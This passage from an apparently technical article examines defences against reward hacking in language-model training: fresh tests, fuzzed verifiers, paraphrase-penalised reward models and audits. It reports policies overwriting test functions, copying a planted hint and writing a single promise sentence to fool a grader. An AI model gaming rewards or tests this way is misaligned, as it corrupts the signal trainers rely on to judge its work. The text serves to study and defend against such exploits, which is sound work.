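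### Fresh tests and fuzzed verifiers

Memorized descriptions would probably fail on newly generated trains, but the trainer would need the true rule to label those trains. Programming tasks often come with a reference solution, which serves the same purpose because the trainer can run it on any new input. A correct program will pass on the new inputs, while one that contains a table of expected outputs will fail on any input outside the table.

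Fresh tests are much weaker against a program that is wrong only in rare cases. A program that fails on a share f of all inputs passes m random tests with probability (1 − f)^m. If f is 1%, it passes 20 tests 82% of the time and 500 tests 0.7% of the time. Fresh tests also don't help if the policy can overwrite the test function, as Wu and Tang's models did.

New tests can be wrong, and wrong tests don't preserve the true reward. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the original tests of the programming benchmark MBPP accepted 15.3% of the programs that an extended set rejected, but only about half of those programs were wrong. In another audit, 61.9% of the tests that a language model wrote to repair weak test sets were defective and rejected the reference solution.

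A trainer can also use perturbations before training to find and fix a verifier's bugs. This is a form of *fuzzing*, in which software engineers feed a program many awkward inputs to see where it breaks. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) generated altered answers whose correctness was known, gave them to deliberately flawed verifiers, and added one fix at a time. The table shows how many incorrect answers each verifier still accepted.

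| Task | Flawed verifier | After one fix | After further fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Takes the first number it finds: 100 of 120 | Requires a marked final answer: 28 | Also checks for contradictions and tightens the tolerance: 0 |
| Code | Counts printed text as a result: 55 of 100 | Requires a returned value: 26 | Adds hidden tests: 0 |

In a separate set of 20 programs modeled on a standard benchmark, the flawed verifier accepted all 16 incorrect programs, while the strict one rejected them all. Both accepted the 4 correct programs. The flaws were also easy to find from the reward alone. In a fixed pool of possible answers, random search found an exploit of the math verifier within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials, and within four in all of them.

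The zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because Ray designed the bugs, the incorrect answers and the fixes together. Ray also didn't train a language model in these experiments. In a more realistic trial with existing software, the math-verify library accepted 10 of 60 incorrect math answers, all of them partial answers that mentioned the right value in passing. A stricter verifier accepted none, but it failed to parse 24 of all 100 answers, compared with 10 for math-verify. Neither rejected any of the 40 correct answers, though Ray warns that an overly strict verifier can.

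### Training reward models on paraphrases

Paraphrasing is the closest equivalent for ordinary prose, which has no object names to swap and no reference solution to run. A paraphrase should deserve the same reward as the original. *reWordBench* tests ten leading reward models on pairs of answers changed in 28 ways, including paraphrases, typos and extra spaces around punctuation. Each change should preserve the answers' meaning or at least which answer is better. In one math test, the correct answers were originally all in a LaTeX box and the incorrect ones all under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the formats lowered one reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

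The proposed remedy builds the invariance into the reward model. For each training answer y with human score s, a language model writes a paraphrase ỹ, and the reward model r learns to minimize

(r(y) − s)² + α(r(y) − r(ỹ))²

The second term penalizes differences between the two versions' scores, with α = 10 in most experiments. Unlike smoothing, this adds no scoring calls during policy training. The table shows accuracy on the original benchmark and after the 28 kinds of changes.

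| Subset | Standard training, original → changed | With the paraphrase penalty, original → changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

On hard chat, the penalty cut the drop in accuracy from 16.6 points to 8.7, but more than half of that improvement came from lower accuracy on the original texts. Accuracy on the changed texts rose by only 3.6 points. On safety, the penalty made both figures worse. It also helped less against paraphrases than one would expect. The drop from paraphrasing alone hardly changed on hard chat and grew slightly on reasoning, so most of the gain in those subsets was on changes that were not used to train the reward model.

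The penalty improved the choice of answers. When each reward model picked the best of 64 answers, an AI judge preferred the penalized model's picks in up to 59% of cases. This is a modest gain, and the experiment did not check for reward hacking.

Jeung and colleagues compared averaging with a similar penalty for their robot graders, using paraphrases that reword only the instruction. Averaging the grades over five rewordings reduced both contradictions and errors, but many contradictions remained. Contradictions fell much further after training with a penalty on the variance between rewordings, though most of that improvement may have come from ordinary training on good labels. For the most far-reaching rewordings, the share of trajectories with contradictory grades dropped from 20.0% in the starting model, which had no training on robot grades, to 5.7%. A dedicated model of the same size,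 trained on robot grades without the penalty, was at 8.6%.

Grades can be consistent and still be inaccurate. When synonyms replaced words in the instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave contradictory grades on only 5.1% of trajectories, but its average grade was still off by about one point on a five-point scale.

### A language model as the perturbation kernel

A trainer could have a language model paraphrase each answer and average the scores instead of retraining the reward model. *Reward Under Attack* includes a small test of how this would affect an exploit. Training a policy with GRPO against a model that grades reasoning steps raised the policy's average reward on new competition problems from 0.246 to 0.641, but its accuracy on the training problems never exceeded about 4%. Paraphrasing the policy's answers lowered the reward to 0.472.

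The paraphrases thus removed 43% of the gain, and an exploit that depends on style would lose much of its advantage. Paraphrasing ordinary solutions lowered the scores given by a larger grader from the same family by only 0.02 on average, so the perturbation lowered the scores of hacked answers much more. But the other 57% of the gain remained, and almost none of it came from correct answers. If the policy had trained on the paraphrased scores, it would probably have learned more of whatever survives paraphrasing.

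In the same study, a policy trained against a different grader, which checks for incorrect steps, learned to write only a single sentence promising to solve the problem step by step. Neither that sentence nor any faithful paraphrase of it would contain a mistake, so averaging over paraphrases would not reduce the exploit's reward.

A paraphraser can also change whether an answer is correct. Suppose it corrects a fraction *a* of wrong answers and introduces errors into a fraction *b* of right ones. With a perfect verifier, right answers then receive an average reward of 1 − *b* and wrong ones receive *a*, so the difference between them shrinks from 1 to 1 − *a* − *b*. If *a* = 20% and *b* = 5%, wrong answers receive an average reward of 0.20 because the paraphraser corrected some of them. A policy could learn to write rough drafts that the paraphraser tends to complete correctly.

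Some unwanted changes are improvements in style. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to rewrite texts so that one attribute changed, such as turning a negative film review into a positive one. GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos as well, so comparing the original's score with the rewrite's would mix the effect of the sentiment with the effect of the typos. *RATE* therefore uses GPT-4o again to turn the rewrite back to the original sentiment, and compares the scores of the two rewrites, both of which have clean spelling. The unwanted effects cancel if they are additive and don't depend on the direction of the rewrite.

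GRPO would cancel a constant style bonus in the same way if the trainer scores only paraphrases. The cancellation is incomplete if paraphrasing raises the scores of messy answers more than those of tidy ones. This uneven gain is harmless when tidiness is irrelevant to the task, but it removes a deserved penalty when the user wanted polished text.

A trainer can filter out paraphrases that change the meaning. Jeung and colleagues had three language models check every reworded instruction and discarded it if any of them detected a difference, even a missing "slowly". In a sample of 210, the filter discarded 24 of the 25 rewordings that human raters had flagged, along with 17 that the raters accepted. Checking that a long proof still makes the same argument is much harder than checking a short instruction.

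### Can the scores of perturbed copies reveal which answers are correct?

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that a verifier's scores alone cannot show which of the accepted answers are correct. The proof assumes that the verifier's only mistakes are accepting incorrect answers. Suppose it accepts answers A and B. A may be correct and B an exploit, or the reverse, or both may be correct. Training uses only the scores, so it produces the same answers, scores, probabilities and gradients in all three cases.

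An alarm based on this record therefore goes off equally often whether or not there are exploits. For the same reason, no method can guarantee the right label for an accepted answer, and no adjustment to training can guarantee fewer exploits without risking fewer correct answers. An update that suppresses B is right in one case and harmful in another.

Scoring perturbed copies only adds more scores from the same verifier, and the proof still applies to those scores alone. Suppose the verifier accepts A and rejects A′, a renamed copy. This verifier never rejects a correct answer, so A′ must be incorrect, but A could still be correct. If the trainer also knows that renaming doesn't change whether an answer is correct, which is information the scores don't provide, then A must be incorrect too.

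Under these assumptions, one rejected copy is enough to reject an answer, so the trainer should use the lowest score among the copies instead of the average. But real verifiers do reject correct answers, which makes the lowest score risky, since one mistaken rejection reduces it more than it reduces the average. At the acceptance rates in the audit of math verifiers, and if rejections were independent, eight equivalent versions of a correct answer would all pass 67% of the time with the most permissive configuration and 0.7% of the time with the strictest.

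The conclusion also depends on whether the claimed invariance holds. Renaming a local variable doesn't change what a program does, but renaming a function makes every test that calls it by its old name fail. A trainer who treated both changes as harmless would reject correct programs.

If the verifier accepts every perturbed copy of an answer, the original proof applies again and the answer may still be an exploit. For example, a trainer can test a sorting program without knowing the right output by shuffling the input and checking that the output stays the same, but a program that always returns an empty list also passes this test.

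*Audits*, which check whether particular accepted answers are correct, can provide the missing information even when no invariance is known. In the experiment accompanying the proof, a small model had to replace a series of digits, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct. Ordinary GRPO taught the model to copy the hint, which is why accuracy fell to 2.2%, as mentioned earlier. The researchers then audited a random quarter of the accepted answers and added a correction that makes the audited exploits less likely without, to a first approximation, slowing the growth in verifier reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* reports that 95.2% of the test answers were then correct, compared with 97.2% when every accepted answer was audited.

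A well-chosen perturbation might have exposed the same exploit. The trainer could change the hint's last two digits and have the model answer again, since a model that does the task properly should give the same answer. But the trainer would first have to suspect the hint, whereas an audit requires only the correct answer.
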